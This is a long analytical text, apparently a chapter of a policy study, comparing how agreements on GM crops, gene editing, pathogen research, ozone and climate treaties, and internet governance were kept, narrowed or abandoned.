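In March 1996 the British government admitted that a fatal brain disease in people was probably linked to beef from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"), after officials had said for years that beef was safe. That autumn the first large shipments of genetically modified American soya reached European ports, mixed with ordinary soya and unlabelled, and environmental groups campaigned against them. The European Commission gave these critics another grievance in January 1997, when it approved a genetically modified maize over the objections of most member governments.

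Supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own products. From October 1998 the Community approved no more modified crops, although no law required it to stop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The Community replaced the directive in 2001, added the new rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004.

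The text of the European rules thus became stricter, but the approval procedure had stopped working for more than five years. Even afterwards, member governments almost never had enough votes to approve or reject a crop, so the Commission usually had to decide. In 2015 the European Union let members ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half of them did. EU farmers grow only one modified crop, a maize approved in 1998, mostly in Spain. Yet the EU imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

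### The Cartagena Protocol and the trade ruling

Talks on a global treaty covering the same subject collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, when a group of grain exporters that included the United States, Canada and Argentina refused terms that nearly everyone else accepted. Governments reached a compromise in Montreal in January 2000. The resulting Cartagena Protocol requires an exporter to get a country's informed consent before first sending it living modified organisms, such as seeds, that will go into the environment. The rules are much lighter for bulk grain meant for food or feed. An importing country may refuse either kind when the science is uncertain.

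The protocol took effect in 2003 and has more than 170 parties, but the United States, Canada and Argentina, exporters whose conduct it was partly meant to govern, never joined. It still counts as kept. This weakness dates from the original bargain, so later public attention can't explain it.

The same three countries challenged the European moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approvals. It also ruled against bans in six member states because no adequate risk assessment supported the bans. The panel declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol, which the complainants had not joined, and did not decide whether modified crops were safe.

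The European Union did not appeal, and the ruling changed little. The general moratorium had already ended. Legal enforcement worked against the delay in approving crops, but it could not make farmers plant them, supermarkets sell them or consumers eat them.

### Why similar science led to different rules

Biologists on both sides of the Atlantic read the same journals, and the EU's food safety agency has repeatedly found particular genetically modified crops as safe as conventional ones. Distrust of genetic engineering as such does not fully explain the split, because Europeans readily accepted insulin made by modified bacteria. Patients could see the benefit of insulin, and its makers kept the bacteria in tanks. A herbicide-tolerant soya bean offered shoppers no obvious benefit, and they had just learned from BSE that officials could be wrong about food.

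The timing also differed. American farmers had planted millions of hectares by the time the controversy became serious, so they, the seed companies and the grain traders all had investments to defend. Europe had almost no such investments yet, and its supermarkets could gain customers by siding against the seed companies. This fits the revised theory of quiet politics, in which business wins noisy disputes when it is united. American food and seed companies were largely united in 2012, when Californians narrowly rejected compulsory labelling after an industry campaign that spent several times as much as its opponents.

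Approval procedures then prolonged the split between Europe and the United States. Europe had to approve each new crop separately, and governments voted whenever they disagreed, so opponents had many chances to block a crop. The American agencies worked under old statutes, and opponents usually needed a lawsuit or a new law to block them.

Protectionism probably played a part, since slow approvals kept out American maize, but it can't have been the main cause. Several of the largest developers of modified crops were European, and the moratorium hurt them too.

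### European rules for gene-edited plants

New genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that the existing rules on genetically modified organisms applied to such plants. Scientists and seed companies objected that breeders could avoid most of those rules by exposing seeds to radiation to produce the same plant.

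On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which creates two categories of plants made with new genomic techniques. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes both. Plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could have produced go through a simpler procedure, and the law then treats them like conventional plants. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old rules, with some adjustments. The techniques can still be patented, subject to safeguards for farmers (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Parliament insisted on excluding plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide from the simpler category (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). The regulation applies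 two years after it enters into force, so not before July 2028.

A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the approval of the NGT regulation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. This time seed companies and farmers were on the same side, and climate change gave supporters a better argument than cheaper weed control had. The European rules count as narrowed, since they will no longer fully cover many edited plants. They move towards the American emphasis on the product, but older kinds of modified crop must still go through the procedure that led to the moratorium.

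### Pathogen research since May 2025

Laboratory safety became a national dispute again after COVID-19, because some people suspect that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, while others think the evidence points to animals. The argument drew attention to gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn how it might evolve naturally. American specialists had been writing rules for such work since 2012. Their latest version, from 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

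The day before, President Trump had signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. NIH moved quickly, and its notice of 18 June gave institutions twelve days to review all their projects (Elliott, 2025). The White House was slower. In September the American magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no new policy and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky work.

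The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, lists seven outcomes, among them making an agent easier to transmit, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that has "a substantial risk" of producing any of them and could seriously harm society. If a project could only "potentially" produce one, a new independent board must review it first. Violators may lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

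Much depends on whether a risk is substantial or potential, but the policy defines neither term precisely. It bans research that poses a substantial risk, yet a footnote asks for possible medical benefits to be weighed against the harm. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said its implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would hamper the response to future outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some effects look hard to justify by pandemic risk. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads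 slowly and is treatable.

Privately funded research largely falls outside the rules, as it did in 1976. Institutions that take federal money must report such work, but the U.S. Government concedes that it would need a new statute to stop all of it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA and calls on Congress to close it.

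The 2024 agreement was abandoned before it took effect, and the policy that replaced it is stricter on paper. A change of government may explain the timing just as well as public attention does, but the pandemic made the subject important enough for a president to act on. NIH had been able to relax its recombinant DNA guidelines without Congress because they were only a condition of funding, and a president could discard the pathogen rules for the same reason.

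### What Asilomar left off its agenda

Critics have long argued that Asilomar succeeded because it avoided the hardest subjects. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as an elite group. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Commercial use also got little attention, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months earlier. The final statement warned of "serious problems" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, but its only rule for such use was the limit on large cultures of harmful products.

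The narrow agenda surely helped the participants agree in four days, but it also left real dangers for others to address. A treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union, which had sent scientists to Asilomar, secretly broke the treaty and used genetic engineering to do so. Containment rules for willing laboratories could not have prevented that.

It is less clear that the omissions explain why the rules lasted. The guidelines survived when critics soon raised the missing subjects in Cambridge and in Congress, and again in the 1980s when NIH's advisory committee took on human gene therapy, with ethicists and lawyers among the reviewers. Commercial crops support the critics better, because Asilomar offered no shared rules for them and governments regulated them differently. But gain-of-function research is a matter of laboratory safety, the one subject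 Asilomar did cover, and there the specialists' rules did not hold. Asilomar's participants had listed experiments with highly dangerous pathogens among those to defer, and the kind of reassuring evidence that settled the argument over *E. coli* has never emerged for them.

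## Ozone and climate: one treaty model with two outcomes

Biologists could relax most of their rules on recombinant DNA because later evidence was reassuring, but in atmospheric science the evidence mostly became more worrying. During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers concluded that common industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and that carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas would warm the planet.

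Governments approached ozone depletion and climate change in the same way. They first signed a framework convention, a treaty that sets a goal and provides for research and regular meetings but contains few limits. After experts reviewed the science, governments negotiated limits in further treaties called protocols. The parties to the ozone treaty have since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. Greenhouse gas emissions reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to UN figures in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), and the United States is leaving the climate convention.

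### Spray cans and the ozone hole

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans because these gases are stable and hardly toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability would let CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where strong sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

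Most American homes had a few spray cans, so the warning became national news. Shoppers switched to pumps and roll-ons, Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and the makers of Johnson Wax gave up CFCs the same year. The federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The change cost little because other propellants were cheaper. Factories went on using CFCs for cooling, foam and cleaning electronics, but public interest had largely faded by the time diplomats began treaty talks in 1982.

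Each side in those talks proposed rules that suited its own industry. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already given up most CFC aerosols and wanted everyone else to do so. The European Community, whose producers still sold heavily to aerosol makers and had spare factories, preferred a cap on production capacity that would have left it room to grow. Neither gave way, so in the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 the parties promised to cooperate on research and share information but did not limit any chemical.

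Eight weeks later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this, and satellite pictures of the "ozone hole" soon reached the public. The discovery made delay much harder to defend, but negotiators did not base the next treaty's limits on it because researchers did not establish the hole's cause until after the treaty was ready.

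In 1980, American producers and users of CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight regulation. In September 1986 the Alliance accepted international limits, partly because a law in the United States alone would not have bound foreign competitors. Some officials in the Reagan administration still resisted. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats, sunglasses and sun lotion over a strong treaty. The idea was widely ridiculed. The Senate then voted 80 to 2 for a strong treaty, and Reagan also backed one.

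Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of three halons, chemicals used to fight fires. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. The next day, a large scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over populated regions as well. Within two weeks, DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them.

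### How the Montreal Protocol works

Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer. The parties cut it much further because the protocol has an adjustment clause. Panels of experts review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Any party can then propose a tighter limit, which the secretariat sends to all parties at least six months before the annual meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the rich countries and most of the developing countries present. Six months after the official notice, the new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament.

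At their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the parties brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996. The adjustment bound all of them ten months later, from 22 September 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Some adjustments are tiny. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 the parties lowered the figure for how strongly methyl bromide, a pesticide, depletes ozone from 0.7 to 0.6, a change that could hardly have justified a vote in some 150 parliaments.

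The clause covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding another requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Copenhagen meeting also adopted an amendment, and some countries took about twenty years to ratify it. The parties have always made adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a large country would obey a limit that the others had passed over its objection.

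A country that refused to join could have gained by selling CFCs to everyone else. Article 4 of the treaty (consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol*, 1987) deals with this by controlling trade with non-members. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, later stopped exporting CFCs to them, and then stopped buying their refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products containing CFCs. These measures hurt non-members little when the treaty had few members, but each new member closed another market to them. South Korea, an exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992 partly for this reason. Taiwan could not join because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state, but it followed the rules anyway. The threat of trade restrictions was credible because members lost little by imposing them and their own producers gained.

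Separate panels assess the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss and the technology for replacing the chemicals. The technology panel relies on working groups of engineers, many from companies that used or sold CFCs. When a firm said it had no substitute, competitors who had found one could contradict it. Governments got better information this way than they would have from lobbying, and companies learned early what the next limits would be. The arrangement also gave industry experts considerable influence, much as Culpepper would predict, but the industry was divided and many of its members wanted the change.

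Developing countries had barely used CFCs before 1987 and objected to paying for a problem that others had caused. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching from CFCs, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on its committee. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both had joined by the end of 1992.

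### Congress, illegal foam and new coolants

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and some of them wanted to undo the American rules on CFCs just before CFC production was due to end. Tom DeLay, a senior congressman who had run a pest-control business, introduced a bill to repeal the rules, and John Doolittle proposed a delay. Arizona passed a law allowing people to make CFCs within the state. At a House hearing in September 1995, DeLay and Doolittle disputed the science. Three weeks later, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen for their work on ozone.

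The bills failed, and American CFC production ended on schedule. The prize had embarrassed the sceptics, but companies had a more practical reason to oppose the bills. They had spent heavily on substitutes and would have lost money if cheap CFCs had stayed on the market. The lobby that had once fought regulation now argued against a delay. President Clinton would probably have vetoed the bills anyway, so the episode was not a full test of what Congress could have done.

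In May 2018 American government scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once common in foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so someone was breaking the rules. People at Chinese factories openly told journalists and campaigners that they used the gas because it was cheap. Scientists later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

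The treaty's reporting system had missed the cheating because it relied on what governments declared. Scientists detected the cheating with instruments that the treaty did not control and mostly did not fund. Whole regions still have no such instruments. When the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, they adopted 22 decisions but could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also discussed another gap, between reports and measurements of the powerful greenhouse gas HFC-23, but agreed only to more research and voluntary data sharing.

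As the treaty phased out CFCs, companies replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but most of which trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, rich countries must cut HFC production and use by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% or 85% in the 2040s. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) forecasts that HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World HFC production and use peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

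Since HFCs were new to the treaty, the amendment needed the US Senate's approval. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (Rabe 2026) recounts that a court struck down federal HFC rules in 2017 and that 13 states passed their own over the next three years. Companies that operated nationwide did not want to deal with 13 sets of rules. They also had substitutes to sell abroad, and the amendment threatened to close markets to countries that stayed outside. In 2020 Congress passed and President Trump signed a law to phase down HFCs, and in September 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. Before that vote, senators agreed 96 to 0 that the United States should try to end China's treatment as a developing country under the treaty, but they did not make their approval depend on success.

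American support has since weakened. Congress has stopped paying into the Multilateral Fund, which had received about a quarter of its money from the United States. At the 2026 meeting, the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, down from $965 million for the previous three. Almost half of the new total is money the fund had not yet spent. In May 2026 Trump announced looser limits on which HFCs companies may put in new equipment, calling the existing rules "ridiculous" and promising lower living costs, according to AFP's *Trump eases 'ridiculous' curbs on greenhouse gases used in refrigerants* (2026). EPA (2026) estimates the total saving at $976 million through 2050, or less than a dollar a year for each American household.

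According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the new rule is fairly narrow and concentrates on food shops and air conditioning for homes and small businesses. The 2020 law still requires the overall phase-down. On the outcome scale, the Montreal Protocol is the clearest example of "strengthened" so far, although the American part of the Kigali Amendment is moving towards "narrowed".

### The climate convention and Kyoto

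Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 through two UN bodies. Volunteer scientists review published research for the panel, which conducts none itself, and governments approve the summaries line by line, by consensus. American officials had preferred a body of governments to a panel of independent scientists, some of whom were already calling for a treaty. This arrangement slows the IPCC down, but it is hard for governments to disown findings that their own delegates approved.

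The IPCC's first report, in 1990, led to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in May 1992 and signed at a summit in Rio de Janeiro that June. Rich countries agreed to a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Senate approved the convention unanimously, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), and the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify it. Because the convention required little beyond reporting, senators had little reason to object, and their approval was weak evidence of whether they would accept binding limits.

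In 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate binding limits for rich countries only. In the United States, coal, oil and car companies and some trade unions campaigned against this. On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would set limits for rich countries but not for developing countries in the same period. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from a coal state, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The negotiators therefore knew four months before they met in Kyoto that the Senate would reject the deal they had in mind.

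Negotiators concluded the Kyoto Protocol anyway. It required industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The American target was a 7% cut. Because forecasters expected American emissions to grow strongly, meeting it would have meant cutting them to about 30% below their projected 2010 level. Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In Putnam's terms, the deal was never inside the American win-set, so the government's failure to ratify it was predictable.

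Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States. Canada, whose emissions had risen far above its limit, gave notice in 2011 that it would leave. The countries that stayed all met their limits for the first period, some by buying credits from others. Many former Soviet bloc countries did so without any effort, because their industry had collapsed after 1990 and left them well under their limits. Japan and Russia then refused limits for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created this period needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties and took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. Kyoto still exists as a legal text, but it has no current limits, so it counts as hollowed out.

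### Copenhagen, Paris and the American exits

More than a hundred heads of government went to Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what should follow Kyoto. Few technical negotiations draw so many leaders. The talks nearly collapsed, and on the last night the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a short accord in which each country would list its own pledge. The full conference works by consensus, and a handful of governments objected to a text that others had written in private, so the conference only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. A year later the parties adopted most of its contents in Cancún, with far fewer leaders present.

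The Paris Agreement of 2015 built on the same idea. Every country must submit a pledge, renew it every five years and report on its progress, but it decides what to pledge and faces no penalty for falling short. The goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. American negotiators took care to avoid a Senate vote. In the final hours they insisted on changing one "shall" to "should", so that the text would not oblige rich countries to adopt national emissions targets and President Obama could join on his own authority.

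Obama's successors could leave the Paris Agreement as easily as he had joined it. Trump gave notice in 2019, and the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined in early 2021. Trump gave notice again after returning to office, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the notice in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

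On 7 January 2026 Trump went further and ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the climate convention and the IPCC (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The government filed its notice of withdrawal from the convention on 27 February, and the exit takes effect one year later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). No country had left the convention before.

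Sue Biniaz, who helped write the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that lawyers disagree about whether a president can leave a Senate-approved treaty without the Senate's consent, though most think a president can. Some lawyers think the Senate's 1992 approval still holds and a future president could simply rejoin, but Joanna Depledge, a historian of the negotiations, thinks the United States would need another two-thirds vote, or 67 senators, and sees "no way back now".

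### What still functions

The American withdrawal has limited practical effect because the government had already stopped taking part. In 2025 it sent nobody to the convention's meetings, filed no emissions report and stopped paying its share of the core budget, about 22%. The financier Michael Bloomberg and other donors have promised to cover the gap. The convention has carried on, as most organisations do when they lose a powerful member. Absent governments can still do damage, as when American officials threatened other countries with tariffs in 2025 over a plan to cut shipping emissions.

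The IPCC has no formal exit, so a government leaves by not attending. American officials have missed its meetings since March 2025, but scientists in other countries and American universities have kept the work going. The universities formed an alliance to nominate authors and pay for their travel. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions on the next set of reports, although the government nominated none. The panel therefore counts as kept, despite a money problem. The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, and other countries' contributions are falling too.

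The Paris system of pledges and reports also works, at least procedurally. By November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges and 140 had filed their first progress reports, of which experts had reviewed 112, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The parties never adopted that document, a draft for the November 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it because it did not clearly mention cutting fossil fuels or raising more money for poorer countries. The summit still adopted many narrower decisions, and about 80 countries signed a separate pledge to use more electricity in place of fuels.

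The pledges are much too weak for the goal. If countries carried out their new pledges in full, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15% lower than in 2025, according to the UN report in Desdemona Despair. To limit warming to about 1.7 or 1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100, emissions would have to fall by 45%. Forecasts of warming this century have nevertheless dropped from above 4°C before Paris to about 2.8°C under current policies, partly because solar and wind power became cheaper. The climate agreements fit "narrowed" best. They now include developing countries, which Kyoto exempted, but in exchange they let every country set its own limit.

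### Cost and the number of industries

Supporters of the Montreal Protocol had fewer people to persuade than supporters of climate treaties. Around twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter of the total, but CFCs brought in only a few per cent of its revenue. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels makes up around 69% of greenhouse gas emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, and nearly every business and household depends on those fuels.

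American officials also had very different estimates of the two treaties' costs and benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected the Montreal limits to cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated a cost of about $325 billion and benefits to the United States of about $12 billion. On these figures, the United States would have gained from the Montreal limits even if no other country had complied, while full compliance with Kyoto by every country would still have left it with a net loss. In an extract reprinted by BlueDot Impact, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that judgements about these costs and benefits largely explain the American position on both treaties.

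The benefit figures support this argument less well than the cost figures do. The EPA counted prevented deaths among people not yet born, over more than a century, while the Kyoto study put a low price on the damage from warming. In 2023 the EPA estimated that damage at $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide, many times more than economists had assumed in the 1990s. Even without the benefits, the costs of the two treaties differ about fifteenfold, and companies respond to costs. The gap is also consistent with the Senate votes, which did not split along party lines. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83 to 0 and warned against Kyoto 95 to 0.

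The Kigali Amendment is a better test than the two original treaties of whether the subject of climate change is enough to defeat an agreement in Washington, because HFCs matter mainly as greenhouse gases. It won 69 votes in a Senate that was bitterly divided over climate policy. One possible explanation is that it affected a few industries, most of which supported it. Another is low salience, since few voters had heard of HFCs. When a president publicly attacked the rules in 2026, he loosened them without trying to leave the treaty, which fits the industry explanation somewhat better.

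### Substitutes and the firms that sell them

The ozone treaty created much of the market for CFC substitutes. Existing substitutes made it easy to replace CFCs in spray cans, but not in refrigerators and car air conditioners. DuPont had looked for replacements in the late 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. The main new coolant for cars went on sale only after governments had agreed to limit CFCs.

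Solar power and batteries have become much cheaper since Copenhagen, but the United States has still withdrawn from Paris twice. The availability of substitutes therefore better explains how fast countries can cut emissions than whether they stay in an agreement. Whether they stay seems to depend more on who sells the substitutes. American companies held patents on the new coolants and expected to sell them worldwide, whereas China makes most of the solar panels and batteries, and the United States is the largest producer of oil and gas.

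The British government at first played down the danger to the ozone layer, when the country's largest chemical company made CFCs, but later called for strong limits on greenhouse gases. A general British attitude to the environment cannot easily explain both positions. Producer interests explain the first well and the second less completely, although Britain's move from coal to North Sea gas had made its climate targets cheaper to meet.

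### Treaty design

The ozone and climate agreements also differ in how they set and enforce limits.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has limits | All parties, with more time for developing countries | Industrialised countries | Every country chooses its own |
| How limits tighten | Adjustment that binds all parties within months | Amendment that binds only countries that ratify it | New pledge every five years |
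| Trade with outsiders | No trade in the listed chemicals | No rule | No rule |
| If a country misses its limit | Help first, then possible loss of trading rights | A larger cut in the next period | Expert review, no penalty |

A country could avoid Kyoto's penalty, a larger future cut, by refusing a limit for the next period or by leaving, as Canada did. Kyoto's parties also took eight years to bring in a second set of limits, while the ozone parties brought in a tighter CFC schedule in ten months.

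The Montreal design worked for a short list of factory-made chemicals, but nobody has shown that it could control carbon dioxide. Customs officers can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but almost every traded product took some fossil fuel to make. Countries would also have refused to let a majority vote tighten their energy limits. The Kigali Amendment shows that the Montreal design can control greenhouse gases when a few companies make them and buyers have alternatives. For ozone, the design probably turned a favourable starting position into a lasting agreement, and it kept South Korea and India in a treaty they might otherwise have avoided.

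### Partisan division

Every Democrat who voted supported the Senate's 1997 resolution against Kyoto, so party politics cannot explain the Senate's opposition. In polls at the time, about half of the voters in each party said global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with two-fifths of Republicans. Industry campaigns and the fight over the treaty had both helped widen the gap. Objections to the treaty's cost came before the partisan split, and that split later gave each new president a reason to reverse the last one's decision on Paris.

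This split has made climate agreements unstable in the United States in a way that costs alone would not. The cost of meeting the Paris pledges did not double between Biden's inauguration and Trump's return, but the party in power changed, and the agreement had no Senate vote, domestic law or supportive industry behind it. The Kigali Amendment has all three. Schonhardt (2025), in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, reported that withdrawal from the ozone treaty was unlikely because it could hurt American businesses. The January 2026 list includes neither the Montreal Protocol nor the Vienna Convention, though according to the same list, the president is still reviewing other agreements.

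## Internet governance: technical bodies under pressure from governments

The internet's technical agreements have lasted through thirty years of quarrels between governments. The usual explanation is that an internet provider that stopped using the same address numbers as everyone else would lose contact with the rest of the network, and its customers would complain within minutes. By contrast, the United States can leave the Paris Agreement and its power stations will run as before. This explanation is partly right, but it accounts for why the network stayed connected much better than for who ended up in charge of it.

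### Protocols, addresses and the root list

Computers on the internet communicate by protocols, which are shared rules for the format and order of messages. Protocols depend on agreed code numbers, so somebody has to keep a list of them. Encrypted web traffic, for example, normally goes to "port" 443 on the receiving machine, and it arrives only because browsers and servers use the same number.

Networks also need addresses that no other network is using. A central registry gives large blocks of addresses to five regional registries, which pass smaller blocks to internet providers and companies.

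People prefer names, such as example.org, to numerical addresses. A computer with no record of where to look up example.org queries a root server to find which machines handle names ending in .org, then queries one of those machines for the address. The root list is a short file recording which machines are responsible for each ending, or top-level domain. If two root lists gave different machines for .org, the same name could lead to two different websites.

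Jon Postel did most of this bookkeeping for a quarter of a century. In 1972, as a graduate student in Los Angeles, he proposed a "numbering czar" for the research network that preceded the internet, and by December he had the job. According to *An Extended Timeline with Citations and Commentary*, by Snyder, Komaitis and Robachevsky, he took the job with him to a research institute at the University of Southern California in 1976 and kept it there until 1998. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the work, which from 1988 was called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Postel regarded anyone who ran a top-level domain as a trustee, and wrote in 1994 that concerns about "rights" and "ownership" were inappropriate.

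By then domain names were becoming valuable. The US National Science Foundation had dropped its ban on commercial traffic in 1992, and in 1995 it let its contractor Network Solutions, which had a monopoly on .com, charge for names that had been free.

### The 1997 plan and the founding of ICANN

In 1996 Postel proposed new top-level domains to compete with .com, and the internet's technical bodies formed a committee to work out the details. Early in 1997 the committee recommended seven new domains and competition among the companies selling names. Under its plan, an oversight committee in Switzerland would include the technical bodies, a trademark association and two UN agencies. One was the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), through which governments coordinate telephone networks and radio frequencies.

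The plan never took effect. A company sued Postel, saying he had promised it the domain .web, and his institute was unwilling to back him, according to a talk by another veteran engineer, Scott Bradner, reported in *NANOG 68* (Huston, 2016). Postel concluded that IANA had to become an institution that could defend itself. Meanwhile, the Clinton administration wanted private companies to lead electronic commerce. In July 1997 the Commerce Department asked the public how to manage domain names, in effect asserting its own authority over them.

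On 28 January 1998, Postel emailed the operators of the root servers that the US government did not run, and asked them to copy the root list from his machine instead of from Network Solutions. Eight servers switched, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. Users noticed nothing, since the two lists were identical, but officials in Washington were furious. Postel reversed the change within a week and called it an experiment. He had shown that one person could take over the root list by email, and the government sped up its plans.

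The US Commerce Department's policy statement of June 1998 called for a private non-profit corporation, based in the United States, that no government or intergovernmental body would control. Five groups proposed designs for it. Postel submitted his draft on 2 October and died two weeks later. In November the department chose the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which had grown out of these discussions.

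It is less obvious why Washington was so determined to keep the ITU out, since it worked happily with the UN's postal union. Huston attributes this determination to the telephone company AT&T, which had lobbied for years against the system under which ITU rules had American carriers pay billions of dollars to foreign ones for connecting calls. There was also a technical objection, since the ITU itself conceded that it could only divide addresses country by country, which would have made traffic much harder to route as the network grew.

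The 1997 plan counts as abandoned, but the work it was meant to protect continued uninterrupted. The US government kept the power to approve changes to the root list. It expected to give up that power by September 2000 but held it until 2016.

### The summits in Geneva and Tunis

Other governments had no equivalent power and objected at a UN summit on the "information society". At its first session, in Geneva in December 2003, they could not agree on who should oversee names and numbers, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a working group. The group proposed four options in 2005, three of which would have transferred oversight from the United States to an international council.

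The United States announced that June that it would keep its role. Two months later, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, after American conservative groups had sent the department thousands of letters opposing it. The request gave critics of the United States a good argument. In September the European Union broke with Washington and proposed a larger role for governments.

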